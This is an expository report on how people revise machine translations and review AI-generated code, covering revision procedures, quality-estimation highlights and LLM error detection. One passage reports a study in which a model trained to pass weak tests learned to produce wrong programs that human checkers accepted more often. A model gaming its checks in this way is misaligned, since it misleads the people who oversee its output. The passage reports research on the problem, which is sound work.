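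In practice, revisers who read the translation alone usually look at the source when something seems wrong, and some specialists have recommended this. Brian Mossop, who wrote a widely used revision manual, reports that people who try it in workshops are often surprised by how many errors they find. Daniel Gile, a translation scholar, advises revisers to concentrate on how the text reads, because he assumes a conscientious translator has already checked the meaning. He makes exceptions for critical texts and for translators the reviser doesn't know or trust. Nobody has checked the meaning of a fresh machine translation, so by Gile's reasoning it should be an exception too.

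*La relecture unilingue* (Robert, 2014) compared four ways of reading human translations. Master's students had translated four press releases of about 500 words each from Dutch into French, and a panel of nine specialists had agreed on which translation errors to count. Sixteen professional revisers then worked on all four texts, using a different procedure for each. They thought aloud and had no time limit.

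| Procedure | Accuracy errors noticed | Accuracy errors corrected | Language and style errors corrected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation alone, source only when in doubt | 31% | 18% | 37% | 20 min 33 s |
| Comparison with the source | 59% | 46% | 41% | 26 min 43 s |
| Comparison, then translation alone | 66% | 54% | 44% | 34 min 3 s |
| Translation alone, then comparison | 55% | 42% | 48% | 31 min 30 s |

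Revisers who read the translation alone corrected only 18% of the accuracy errors, even though they had the source beside them on paper. Revisers did significantly better with all three procedures that included a comparison with the source. The four procedures did not differ significantly for language and style, and reading the translation alone did not save a significant amount of time over making a single comparison.

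For all errors combined, the advantage of a single comparison over reading the translation alone narrowly missed statistical significance in this analysis. Robert (2013) reports additional tests in *Translation Revision*, the abstract of her doctoral thesis, and concludes that all three procedures with a comparison are better than reading the translation alone.

The 18% may be optimistic for machine translation. Revisers could find an accuracy error this way only if something in the French made them look at the Dutch, and a fluent machine draft probably gives them fewer reasons to look.

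Brunette, Gagnon and Hine (2005) had translators revise 23 translations against the source and then, some days later, revise the same translations without it. The translators made fewer real improvements the second time, even though already knowing the texts should have helped them, but they also introduced fewer errors. The researchers had expected an experienced reviser to manage without the source, but they still called revising without it "irrational" and less helpful than no revision at all.

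### Source first or translation first

A reviser who compares every sentence can read either the source or the translation first. Mossop recommends reading the translation first, because the wording of the source can interfere with the reviser's judgement of the target language. The argument for starting with the source is that the reviser can work out what the sentence should mean before being influenced by the translation.

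Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, found a striking difference in favour of starting with the translation. Nine translation students and recent graduates had 40 minutes to revise a human Danish translation of a Spanish mobile-phone advertisement. The translation had 514 words and 45 errors, some of them planted. The participants chose their own procedure and described it in interviews afterwards.

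| | Started with the translation | Started with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 4 |
| All errors noticed (range) | 49–80% | 38–47% |
| Accuracy and completeness errors noticed | 26 of 40 (65%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |

All five participants who started with the translation did better than all four who started with the source. If order made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 126 times. But Ipsen and Dam noticed the pattern afterwards and had not set out to test reading order. Participants chose their own order, so the better revisers may simply have preferred to start with the translation. One participant also spent part of the 40 minutes reading the whole source text first.

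The three best revisers said they consulted the source only when in doubt, yet they noticed 18 of their 24 accuracy and completeness errors. This seems to contradict Robert's result. Perhaps more of the errors in the advertisement looked odd in Danish, or these three were just very good. They may also have looked at the Spanish more often than they remembered, since the screen recordings couldn't show where they were looking. Robert's result is more convincing because every reviser used every procedure, so differences in ability can't explain it.

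Volkart and colleagues found that students corrected about as many errors in machine translations whether they read the source or the translation first. The researchers controlled the order by hiding the other text behind a button, so this is better evidence than Ipsen and Dam's study, where participants chose their own order. Robert describes a similar result for human translations, from a 2009 study by Alexander Künzli. Order made a significant difference in only one of three texts, where revisers who began with the source did worse.

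The order in which the source and draft appeared did change how the students in Volkart and colleagues' study worked. When the source appeared first, they opened the draft after an average of 4.2 seconds. When the draft appeared first, they spent 57.8 seconds on it before opening the source. Some edited the whole segment first, in effect reading the translation alone and checking the source at the end. Someone who has just spent a minute improving "The drug relieved the symptoms" may then read the German mainly to confirm that translation, although the equal correction rates don't suggest that this happened often. Either order seems acceptable if the post-editor reads the full source sentence before confirming the segment.

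### Hearing the source while reading the translation

A computer voice can read the source aloud while the reviser looks at the translation. This may help because eye-tracking studies have found that revisers' eyes tend to stay on the translation. A reviser who hears the whole source sentence at least hears words they might otherwise miss, such as the German "nicht" ("not").

*Speech Synthesis in the Translation Revision Process* (Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară, 2019) tested whether hearing the source text helps revisers. Five professional translators and six trainees revised a human translation of a 298-word French financial report. The translation had failed a translation company's recruitment test, and the researchers added further errors, such as "Oaxley" for the brand Oakley, to bring the total to 33, ten of them accuracy errors. Six people revised in silence and five could listen to the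 French, which they did for nearly every segment. The group with sound did better, especially on accuracy errors.

Each group had five or six people, so one very good reviser could have produced much of the difference, and the result needs repeating. Most participants preferred working with sound, but they disagreed about whether it helped them concentrate or work faster. In *Speech Technologies for Translation and Revision*, Secară and Ciobanu quote one reviser who found it "very useful for picking up subtle content errors" and another who found it slightly disruptive.

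*The impact of using text-to-speech (TTS) in post-editing machine translation (PEMT) workflows* (2024) reports that 14 of 21 participants preferred post-editing with a computer voice. This preference doesn't show that they found more errors, but a post-editor whose software can read the source aloud could easily try it. They would still have to check the spelling of names by eye, because "Ray-Ban" and "Rayban", for example, sound the same.

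### One pass or two

Many manuals recommend two readings. In Mossop's ideal procedure, the reviser reads the translation alone, compares it with the source, then rereads the translation and checks the figures separately. Mossop acknowledges that he based this advice on logic because there was no research to draw on.

Robert and Van Waes (2014), in *Selecting a translation revision procedure*, compared the same four procedures as Robert and found no significant difference between a single comparison and either two-pass procedure. They concluded that a second reading "does not seem to be worth the effort".

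Suppose a press release has ten accuracy errors. Going by the averages in Robert's table, a reviser who compares the translation with the source instead of reading the translation alone spends about six more minutes and corrects 2.8 more errors. Adding a final reading of the translation takes another seven minutes and corrects 0.8 more, a gain that may be due to chance. But with only 16 revisers, the study could easily have missed a small but real benefit.

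In both of Robert's two-pass procedures, the extra pass was a reading of the translation alone, which unsurprisingly did little for accuracy. None of these experiments tested a second comparison with the source or compared one pass with two on machine translation. People also introduce errors while editing machine translation, as Minder and colleagues' post-editors did. Reading the finished text once should catch slips such as a repeated word or a verb that no longer agrees with its subject.

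### The same person or a second one

Some international organisations let experienced translators revise their own work. Ciobanu and colleagues consider this risky, because experienced linguists also miss errors when they revise. Giving the same post-editor more time can help them catch a careless slip, but a colleague is more likely to notice that they misunderstood a German word.

The second person has to compare the translation with its source as well. Even then, revisers who expect a finished text may change too little, as perhaps happened when Zouhar and colleagues gave them raw machine output. If the company has only part of the text revised, which Ciobanu and colleagues describe as widespread, the second person may never see the sentence.

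How much a second person adds is uncertain. If two people each caught 60% of the errors independently, 16% would remain. More would probably remain in practice, because the errors the first person missed are likely to be harder to catch than average. A fair test would give post-editors in one group extra time to compare the translation with the source again, and in the other group give that time to a colleague instead. None of the studies above did this.

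### Sentence by sentence or as a whole document

*LangMark* describes working in segments as standard industry practice. Segments make comparison easier because the post-editor doesn't have to search for the matching source sentence. If the German segment has three clauses and the English only two, the missing clause is fairly easy to see.

Other errors become visible only in a longer stretch of text. The trial report might mention two pages later that the company abandoned the drug because it had no effect. Someone reading the whole document could notice that this contradicts "The drug relieved the symptoms" and go back to the German. A segment can also be too short to show which meaning is right. *LangMark* tested how well language models could correct the drafts automatically. The models did worse on short segments that needed editing, which the paper attributes to the lack of context.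 People who see one short phrase at a time may have similar trouble.

The experiments used different layouts, but none compared them. Robert's revisers had the translation in a Word file and the source on paper, while Ciobanu and colleagues' participants worked in segments. It seems sensible to compare the texts segment by segment and then, if there is time, read the translation as continuous text. This reading can't replace the comparison, because most documents don't repeat their important facts.

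### A targeted pass for errors that fluency hides

Robert's revisers left about half of the accuracy errors uncorrected even when they compared the whole translation with its source. A reviewer could use a second pass to look only for errors that are hard to notice in a fluent sentence. These include changes to negations, numbers and names, omissions, wrong terms, and words such as "only" that apply to the wrong part of the sentence.

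The post-editor reads each source sentence before its translation, because the translation contains no trace of a word the machine left out. They find each number, name and negation in the source and look for its counterpart in the translation. Then they check the translation for any that are not in the source.

Here is an invented paragraph from the trial report. A real draft would seldom have so many errors in four sentences.

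| German source | Machine draft |
|---|---|
| Die Studie am Universitätsklinikum Freiburg dauerte anderthalb Jahre. | The study at Fribourg University Hospital lasted two and a half years. |
| Das Medikament hat die Symptome nicht gelindert. | The drug relieved the symptoms. |
| Siebzehn Patienten brachen die Behandlung auf ärztlichen Rat ab. | Seventeen patients discontinued the treatment. |
| Schwerwiegende unerwünschte Ereignisse traten nur bei der höheren Dosis auf. | Only serious side effects occurred at the higher dose. |

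The English reads well throughout. The targeted pass finds six errors:

| Check | German | Draft | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "nicht" (not) | Missing | "did not relieve" |
| Numbers | "anderthalb" (one and a half) | "two and a half years" | "a year and a half" |
| Names | "Freiburg", here the German city | "Fribourg", a Swiss city | "Freiburg" |
| Omissions | "auf ärztlichen Rat" (on medical advice) | Missing | "on medical advice" |
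| Terms | "unerwünschte Ereignisse" (adverse events) | "side effects" | "adverse events" |
| What a modifier applies to | "nur" (only) applies to the dose | "Only" applies to the side effects | "only at the higher dose" |

Some of these checks require more than matching words. The Swiss city is also called Freiburg in German, so the post-editor may have to look up the hospital. An adverse event is any medical problem during a trial, whatever caused it, while "side effects" implies that the drug caused them. To check "only", the post-editor can compare what each sentence rules out. The German rules out serious adverse events at the lower dose, while the draft rules out mild side effects at the higher one.

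The corrected paragraph reads: "The study at Freiburg University Hospital lasted a year and a half. The drug did not relieve the symptoms. Seventeen patients discontinued the treatment on medical advice. Serious adverse events occurred only at the higher dose."

Searching the source for "nicht" would miss negations expressed with "kein" (no), "ohne" (without), "weder … noch" (neither … nor) or a prefix, as in "unwirksam" (ineffective). "Kaum" (hardly) is also worth checking.

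None of the experiments above tested a pass like this. The argument for it is that people do miss these errors, as the eBay post-editor in Picinini and Ueffing's study did with modifiers and omissions. But a checklist can also distract reviewers from errors it doesn't list. For example, the mistranslated "turned to" that Yamada's students missed was an ordinary verb, so the six checks might not have caught it. A targeted pass should therefore follow a full comparison rather than replace it.

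### What current instructions ask post-editors to do

*LangMark*'s instructions for post-editors have three steps. In the first, "READ", they compare the source with the machine translation and "decide quickly" which parts they can use. In the second, "EDIT", they make the necessary changes while keeping as much of the draft as possible. In the third, "QA", they look up key terms, run standard quality checks, and make sure spelling and punctuation are correct.

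The instructions also list typical errors of neural systems. Compared with the six checks above, the list covers some items well and others hardly at all:

| Check | *LangMark*'s list of typical errors |
|---|---|
| Negation | Not mentioned |
| Numbers | Adapt measurements, dates and other numerals to the client's guidelines |
| Names | Capitalisation of product names |
| Omissions | Mentioned, as are additions |
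| Terms | Mentioned in detail |
| What a modifier applies to | Not mentioned |

The post-editors were supposed to deliver accurate translations, so a missing "not" was certainly an error under these rules. But the only step that explicitly requires comparing the two texts also requires quick decisions, and the final step doesn't explicitly require checking the meaning against the source again. These priorities may suit marketing texts, where an unapproved product term is a common problem and a reversed negation probably does less harm than in a trial report.

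Mentioning an error in the instructions is no guarantee that people will find it. In an experiment on English-to-Greek machine translation, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, told 20 translators to fix omissions, additions, mistranslations and wrong terms, and not to make stylistic changes. Ten had more than five years' experience and ten had three years or less. They post-edited two texts of about 140 words each from Google Translate, without dictionaries or internet access. One annotator then judged the edits word by word:

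| Average per text | Experienced | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary edits made correctly | 26 | 17 |
| Necessary edits made incorrectly | 3 | 5 |
| Necessary edits missed | 11 | 17 |
| Share missed or made incorrectly | 35% | 56% |
| Unnecessary changes of preference | 8 | 4 |

A single mistake can require edits to several words, so these percentages can't be compared with miss rates from studies that count whole errors. But even the experienced translators missed many necessary changes and made others that the instructions had told them to avoid. Nobody has shown that instructions to check for specific errors in a separate pass would work better, but adding negations, names and modifiers to a list like *LangMark*'s would take almost no effort.

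### What a second pass costs and who pays for it

Ciobanu and colleagues set time limits in line with a professional expectation of about 5,000 words a day. At that volume, the extra seven minutes per 500 words in Robert's experiment would add more than 70 minutes a day. A targeted pass might add about four minutes per 500 words, or 40 minutes a day, if 500 words make about 25 sentences and each takes ten seconds. The ten seconds are a guess, and dense technical sentences would take longer.

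Post-editors can fairly object that clients do not pay for this time. On a fixed rate per word, someone who adds 40 minutes of checking earns less per hour, while the client gets the benefit. Horguelin and Brunette recommend several steps in their revision manual but admit that revisers usually read a text only once.

If the job pays for only one pass, the post-editor should use it to compare the translation with the source, because reading the source is a small part of the work. Volkart and colleagues' students spent 4.2 seconds reading a source segment and roughly two minutes on the segment as a whole, mostly on research and editing. Post-editors can also save time by leaving acceptable wording alone, which the experienced translators in Stasimioti and Sosoni's study often failed to do.

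Where a mistake could do serious harm, the translation company can sell the targeted pass as a separate service. It can also limit the pass to certain sections, such as the results and dosage sections of a trial report. If the client declines, the post-editor can still make some of the checks during the single editing pass by finding the negations, numbers and names in each source sentence before confirming its translation.

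## Using automatic error highlights and quality scores

Quality estimation software predicts, without a reference translation, how good a translation is or which of its words are wrong. Translation companies can use it to highlight doubtful words for post-editors, much as some AI tools comment on doubtful lines of code, or to decide which segments people should review. In the *QE4PE* experiment, professionals who saw highlights corrected more of the planted errors, although only six people worked in each condition. Leaving segments unreviewed is riskier than highlighting words, because nobody reads the errors that the software misses.

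### How software scores segments and marks words

Some quality-estimation models are trained on translations in which people have marked the errors. One, xCOMET-XXL, takes a source sentence and its draft translation and returns a score and a list of suspect passages, each labelled minor, major or critical. Reviewers can sort segments by score and use the marked passages to find what to correct. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), which checked translated test questions for language models, used xCOMET's scores to measure the quality of each set. It then had a language model mark individual errors, which were mostly mistranslations rather than faults of style.

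Other methods use the translation model's own uncertainty. In *QE4PE*, the researchers calculated the model's probability for each word of the draft ten times, each time with a different random part of the model switched off:

**uncertainty of a word = variance of log p(word | source sentence, earlier words of the translation) over the ten runs**

Suppose the draft is again "The drug relieved the symptoms", with the "not" missing. "Symptoms" gets a probability of 0.1 in some runs and 0.8 in others, so the software highlights it. "Relieved" gets about 0.6 every time and stays unmarked, because the model is consistently wrong about it. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial translation service usually don't have.

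Both methods mark words in the translation, so when the translation omits something, the software can at best highlight a neighbouring word and leave the post-editor to work out why.

### Thirteen planted errors in *QE4PE*

*QE4PE* involved 42 professionals. In the main task, 24 of them edited translations from English, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Six others had edited the drafts beforehand to produce one set of highlights, and the remaining 12 graded the results. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,760 words in all. For each language, the researchers assigned three editors to each of the four conditions, balancing the groups by working speed.

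They also planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a deleted negation. Each condition therefore offered 78 opportunities to correct one (13 errors and six editors):

| Highlights shown | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Words that at least two of three other professionals had changed | 65% | 63% |
| Passages marked by xCOMET-XXL | 62% | 60% |
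| Words the translation model was uncertain about | 100% | 60% |

Editors corrected 34 of the 78 errors without highlights and 47 to 49 with them, or about 40% more. The share they missed fell from 56% to between 37% and 40%. *QE4PE* describes the gain as 16–20% more errors, which must mean percentage points.

Three wrong acronyms in a single document account for much of this gain. Nobody without highlights corrected any of them. Excluding the acronyms, the correction rate was 57% without highlights and 65–70% with them. Highlights brought no gain for the deleted negation, which had turned "no significant differences" into significant ones. Three of the six editors without highlights restored it, compared with two or three in each of the other conditions, even though both automatic methods had marked the error in both languages.

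Highlighting an error doesn't guarantee that editors will correct it. The uncertainty method marked every planted error, yet editors left 40% of them in the text. They may have learned to ignore the highlights, which covered 16–20% of the text. Editors changed only a quarter of the highlighted characters in Italian and a fifth in Dutch. The method would also probably detect a smaller share of the model's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the planted errors by hand, and the model is probably less uncertain about errors it produced itself.

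The annotators' counts of all major errors in a sample of 148 segments are less encouraging:

| Major errors, average per editor | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Other professionals' changes highlighted | 6 | 32 |
| xCOMET highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |

Italian editors with automatic highlights left more major errors in the text than those without. Each figure comes from only three people, so this difference may reflect who happened to be in which group, and so may the gain on the planted errors.

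Most editors said the highlights had not influenced their work or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". The highlights may still have helped, since people can't easily tell what they would have missed. They didn't make people consistently faster. Two thirds of the editors were slower on medical abstracts with highlights than they later were without them, some taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster with highlights on social media posts.

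The drafts came from NLLB 3.3B, an open model from Meta that is well behind the LLMs now leading the WMT rankings. The researchers also chose documents that were hard for it, and the sample had roughly one major error for every three or four segments. With better drafts, a larger share of the highlights would be false alarms unless detection also improved.

### Whether highlights find errors or provoke edits

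Editors in *QE4PE* changed highlighted text more often than other text. The highlights may have been in the right places, or editors may have felt obliged to change whatever was marked. To find out which, the researchers compared the highlights shown to one group with the changes made by editors who had never seen them.

Suppose the software highlights 100 words in a 1,000-word text. Editors who see the highlights change 30 of those words and 90 of the other 900, so they are three times as likely to change a highlighted word (30% against 10%). Editors who don't see the highlights change 15 of the same 100 words and 45 of the other 900. They make half as many changes, but the ratio is still three, so the highlights must be on words that people want to change anyway. If the editors without highlights had changed both groups of words at the same rate, that would mean the highlights had merely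 provoked edits.

These are the actual ratios:

| Source of highlights | Italian, highlights visible | Italian, never shown | Dutch, highlights visible | Dutch, never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other professionals' changes | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| xCOMET | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Uncertainty | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Random words | – | 1.2 | – | 1.1 |

All three kinds of highlights did better than random ones, so they located words that needed attention. But Italian and Dutch editors reacted to them differently. Italian editors with highlights changed 12–16% of the text, compared with 5% for those without, and made more changes even where nothing was marked. Dutch editors with highlights changed less than those without (9–11% compared with 14%) and concentrated on the marked words. In social media posts, Dutch editors who saw xCOMET's highlights changed 8% of the unmarked text,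 while those without highlights changed 17% of the same text.

The Dutch result may come from one unusually heavy editor among the three who worked without highlights. That editor changed 32% of the social media text and 19% of the medical text, while the other two averaged about 12% and 6%, close to the figures for Dutch editors with highlights. This is a simpler explanation than highlights making the Dutch editors neglect the rest of the text, or than the cultural factors that *QE4PE* suggests may explain the difference between the languages. The Italian comparison also depends on only three people without highlights, though none of them stands out as much.

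The planted errors test more directly whether unmarked text gets less care, although the test is very small. xCOMET failed to mark three of the 13 errors in either language. Editors who saw its highlights corrected these three 36% of the time, about as often as editors who saw no highlights (39%).

### Language models that detect critical errors

Language models can now find far more serious errors than xCOMET. For Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. The researchers used two of them as the standard and compared the third, along with various programs, against it:

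| | Severe errors found | Marks for severe errors that matched an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65% | 65% |
| Three language models combined | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 75% | 64% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 34% | 37% |

The best setup found more of the severe errors than a human expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. Across all severities, though, fewer than half of the combined system's marks matched an expert's. Some of the unmatched marks may be real errors that the experts overlooked, but a post-editor would still see many questionable highlights. Popov and colleagues had also refined the instructions for the models and supplied examples on which several linguists had agreed, so a company that simply asks a chatbot to find the mistakes should expect worse results.

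*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports weaker results from four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, that were given no worked examples. It measures agreement with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of marks that are right, and is 1 when both are perfect. For omissions, human annotators scored 0.36 against one another, and the models scored between 0.06 and 0.30 against the humans. The models also usually gave the wrong position for an error, so the researchers had to search the text for the words the models had quoted. Highlighting software would need to do the same to mark the right words.

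Language models can catch some fluent mistranslations. In an example from *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), a Chinese sentence meaning that the battery is in use was translated as "The battery is working", and GPT-4o correctly marked "working" as a major error.

Tests with artificial errors can make detection seem easier than it is. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked models to decide whether German translations of English sentences contained a critical error. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a curated set containing artificially altered translations, but only 0.33 on a set from WMT's 2021 competition, where the changes in meaning were subtler. Training GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, on about 170,000 labelled examples raised its score on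 the WMT set from 0.30 to 0.51. Newer models may do better, but a company should still test a detector on errors from its own machine translations before relying on it.

### Translating the draft back

Another automatic check is back-translation, in which software translates the draft back into the source language. This works well for the trial sentence, because "The drug relieved the symptoms" should come back as a German sentence without "nicht". But back-translation can also hide an error. In the *LangMark* example where "pitch" became the German for "tar", the German word could easily come back as "pitch", which also means tar in English.

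In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák et al., 2021), 52 English speakers used machine translation to write short messages, such as hotel requests, in Czech or Estonian. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers who rated the messages found no significant improvement in quality. Highlighting doubtful words did not help either, though the software that chose the words was poor at finding errors.

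Back-translation was more useful than error highlights in an experiment reported in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). Seventy-three English speakers with little or no Spanish judged whether translated Covid-19 guidance was safe to pass on to a neighbour. Those with a back-translation made the right decision 72% of the time, compared with 65% for those with xCOMET highlights. Of these two groups, only the back-translation group improved significantly on their initial judgements. Participants did best, at 77%, when they saw a table of questions answered once from the English and once from the back-translation.

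The two experiments set different tasks. Ki and colleagues asked people to spot bad translations, which made up half of the examples. In the other experiment, participants had to rephrase English messages to improve their Czech and Estonian translations, which were mostly good already, averaging about 4.2 out of 5. We can infer little about post-editors from either result, because they can compare the draft with the source. A post-editor who finds a back-translation reassuring should still make that comparison.

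### When unmarked text gets less care

Highlights can do harm if people read the remaining text less carefully. How much this matters depends on how many errors the software marks. Suppose a draft has ten serious errors and, as in *QE4PE*, a post-editor corrects 44% of them without highlights and 60% of those that the software marks:

| Errors marked | Corrected if care stays the same | Correction rate on unmarked errors at which the gain disappears |
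|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 4.9 | 37% |
| 6 of 10 | 5.4 | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.7 | None: highlights help even at 0% |

Without highlights, the post-editor would correct 4.4 errors. If the software marks only three errors, as xCOMET might on Popov and colleagues' figures, the benefit disappears if the post-editor becomes slightly less careful. If it marks eight, as the best language models might, highlights help even if the post-editor ignores all the unmarked text. The calculation assumes that people would still act on 60% of the marked errors. That is far from certain when a better draft produces more false alarms.

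Highlights should therefore be most useful when the software finds most of the serious errors and marks little else. They are least useful when it misses the kind of error that matters most in the text, such as omissions in a contract. Telling people that a segment is clean seems especially risky, because the software may have missed an error. Ki and colleagues' participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors" when xCOMET found nothing.

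A cautious post-editor can compare the whole segment with its source before switching on the highlights. That way they read the unmarked text in full, and the highlights give them a second chance to catch errors they missed. *QE4PE* did not test this order. Its editors saw the highlights from the start and could remove them with a button.

### Skipping segments with high scores

A company can also use the scores to send people only the low-scoring segments. In an invented example, a large job contains 200 serious errors, and 70% of them are in the segments that the software sends for review. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they are given:

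| | Review everything | Review only low-scoring segments |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors sent to people | 200 | 140 |
| Caught | 160 | 112 |
| Missed by reviewers | 40 | 28 |
| In segments nobody reviewed | 0 | 60 |
| Serious errors left | 40 | 88 |

The general rule is:

**errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share sent to people × catch rate)**

The client receives more than twice as many errors as before, but a manager who looks only at the reviewed segments would see 28 missed errors instead of 40 and might conclude that quality had improved.

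The company could let reviewers spend the saved time on the remaining segments, but in this example even perfect reviewers would miss the 60 errors in the skipped segments. If the software sent 90% of the errors for review, reviewers would need to catch 89% of those to match a full review. The company therefore needs to know both how many segments it can skip and what share of the serious errors they contain.

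Scores may not reliably identify safe segments. In *QE4PE*, annotators found that professionals had greatly improved the medical abstracts, but xCOMET's scores showed no improvement. If a score stays the same when someone corrects an error, it probably wouldn't have flagged that segment for review. People also often disagree about which segments are free of errors. On the translations tested by Almaghout and colleagues, the F1 score for error-free segments was only 0.10 between human annotators and at most 0.15 between humans and models. Many of the segments were several sentences long, which leaves more room for disagreement about small faults, so agreement might be better on whether a segment has a serious error.

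Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering out apparently error-free segments reduced the cost of annotating translations by 24%. A company may reasonably accept some extra errors in product reviews or internal messages for such a saving. It should not do so in the results section of a trial report, at least until it has checked a sample of high-scoring segments, or planted errors among them, to find out how many serious errors they contain.

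## What people catch and miss when they read AI-generated code

Reviewers miss many defects in code that people wrote, and it is unclear whether they miss more in AI-generated code. In the closest experiment, students accepted more of a model's wrong programs after the model was trained with rewards for passing simple tests. Records from companies and open-source projects cover far more reviews, but they show how much people reviewed rather than which defects they missed.

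### How many defects reviewers find in human-written code

Two online experiments with planted defects provide a baseline. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Each version had an ordinary bug that appeared only in a corner case, plus one of two security flaws. In one, the program pasted a user's input into a database query, so an attacker could type in a command (SQL injection). In the other, the program didn't check a number, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one.

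In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a 160-line code change for registering users. After a database error, the code wrote the user's password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers told some reviewers to look for security problems and gave the others no special instructions.

| Planted defect | Reviewers | Found it |
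|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | 146 | 52% |
| SQL injection | 80 | 65% |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 21% |
| Password in the log, no special instructions | 33 | 3% |
| Password in the log, told to look for security problems | 117 | 46% |
| MD5, no special instructions | 33 | 21% |
| MD5, told to look for security problems | 117 | 62% |

A reviewer who misses half of the ordinary bugs in AI-generated code is therefore doing no worse than these people did with human-written code. Detection also depends heavily on the type of defect. SQL injection and the unchecked number have the same cause, but SQL injection is a textbook example that many developers recognise on sight. When Braz and colleagues warned people that the code contained a vulnerability, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number.

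The reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code that nobody was going to use, so they may do better at work. Each experiment also had only a few defects, and different defects would have produced different percentages. A fair comparison of human-written and AI-generated code would have to plant the same defects in both.

### Wrong programs that students accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept wrong programs before and after a model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches it to produce answers that people rate highly. They did not have enough human ratings of code, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose two because students in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple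 tests.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from the original and the trained model, without knowing which model had written them. They had 10 minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. The trained model was hardly any better at solving the problems, but the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often. On problems that both models got wrong, the students accepted the trained model's programs 18.3 points more often than the original's.

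The trained model's programs were less readable but had fewer of the common errors that people check for, and some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote. The shipping function from the earlier example is wrong only for orders of exactly €100, so it would have earned a reward in this training if the two tests used orders of €50 and €150.

The students didn't know which programs came from the trained model, so they can't have checked those programs less carefully because they trusted the model more. The errors had probably become harder to find, which is also the better-supported explanation for what Yamada saw with neural machine translation.

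But the model in this experiment barely got better at programming, so the experiment does not show that people miss a larger share of errors as models improve. Its reward also copied the students' weak testing, and training with thorough tests would have penalised the same programs. The model was small and far less capable than current systems.

### Where programmers look

Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, tracked students' eyes while they programmed the game Minesweeper. They spent 20 minutes working with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code inside the editor, and 20 minutes with another person, half of it typing and half watching. Of the 21 students, 15 had usable recordings:

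| Average per word or symbol of code | With Copilot | Typing with a partner | Watching a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total reading time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |

Students spent 12% less time on each word or symbol with Copilot than when they watched a partner. Five programmers who didn't know where the code came from found it about equally readable in all three conditions, so easier code doesn't obviously explain the difference. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

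However, these students were writing a program, not reviewing a finished one. A partner's code appears letter by letter, which tends to hold the reader's attention, while Copilot can insert a whole block at once. The students also produced more code with Copilot in the same time, so they had less time to read each line. Al Madi did not count errors, so the study can't show whether the students missed more of them with Copilot.

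By contrast, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes another eye-tracking study, in which programmers who knew that code came from an LLM searched it more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

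| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. On these figures, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests in total, while the number with no human comment roughly quadrupled.

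If this company's reviewers caught half of the defects in the changes they read, the drop in coverage alone would raise the share of all defects that human review misses from about 56% to 66%. This assumes that defects are spread evenly across changes and ignores anything the AI reviewers caught.

A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they studied it and found nothing wrong, or because an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points, so the lack of comments does not prove that they read it carelessly. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to be reviewed by a person. Reviewers seem to have treated AI-generated code no more casually than other code, but they had much more to review.

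### Why steady revert rates do not show that nothing was missed

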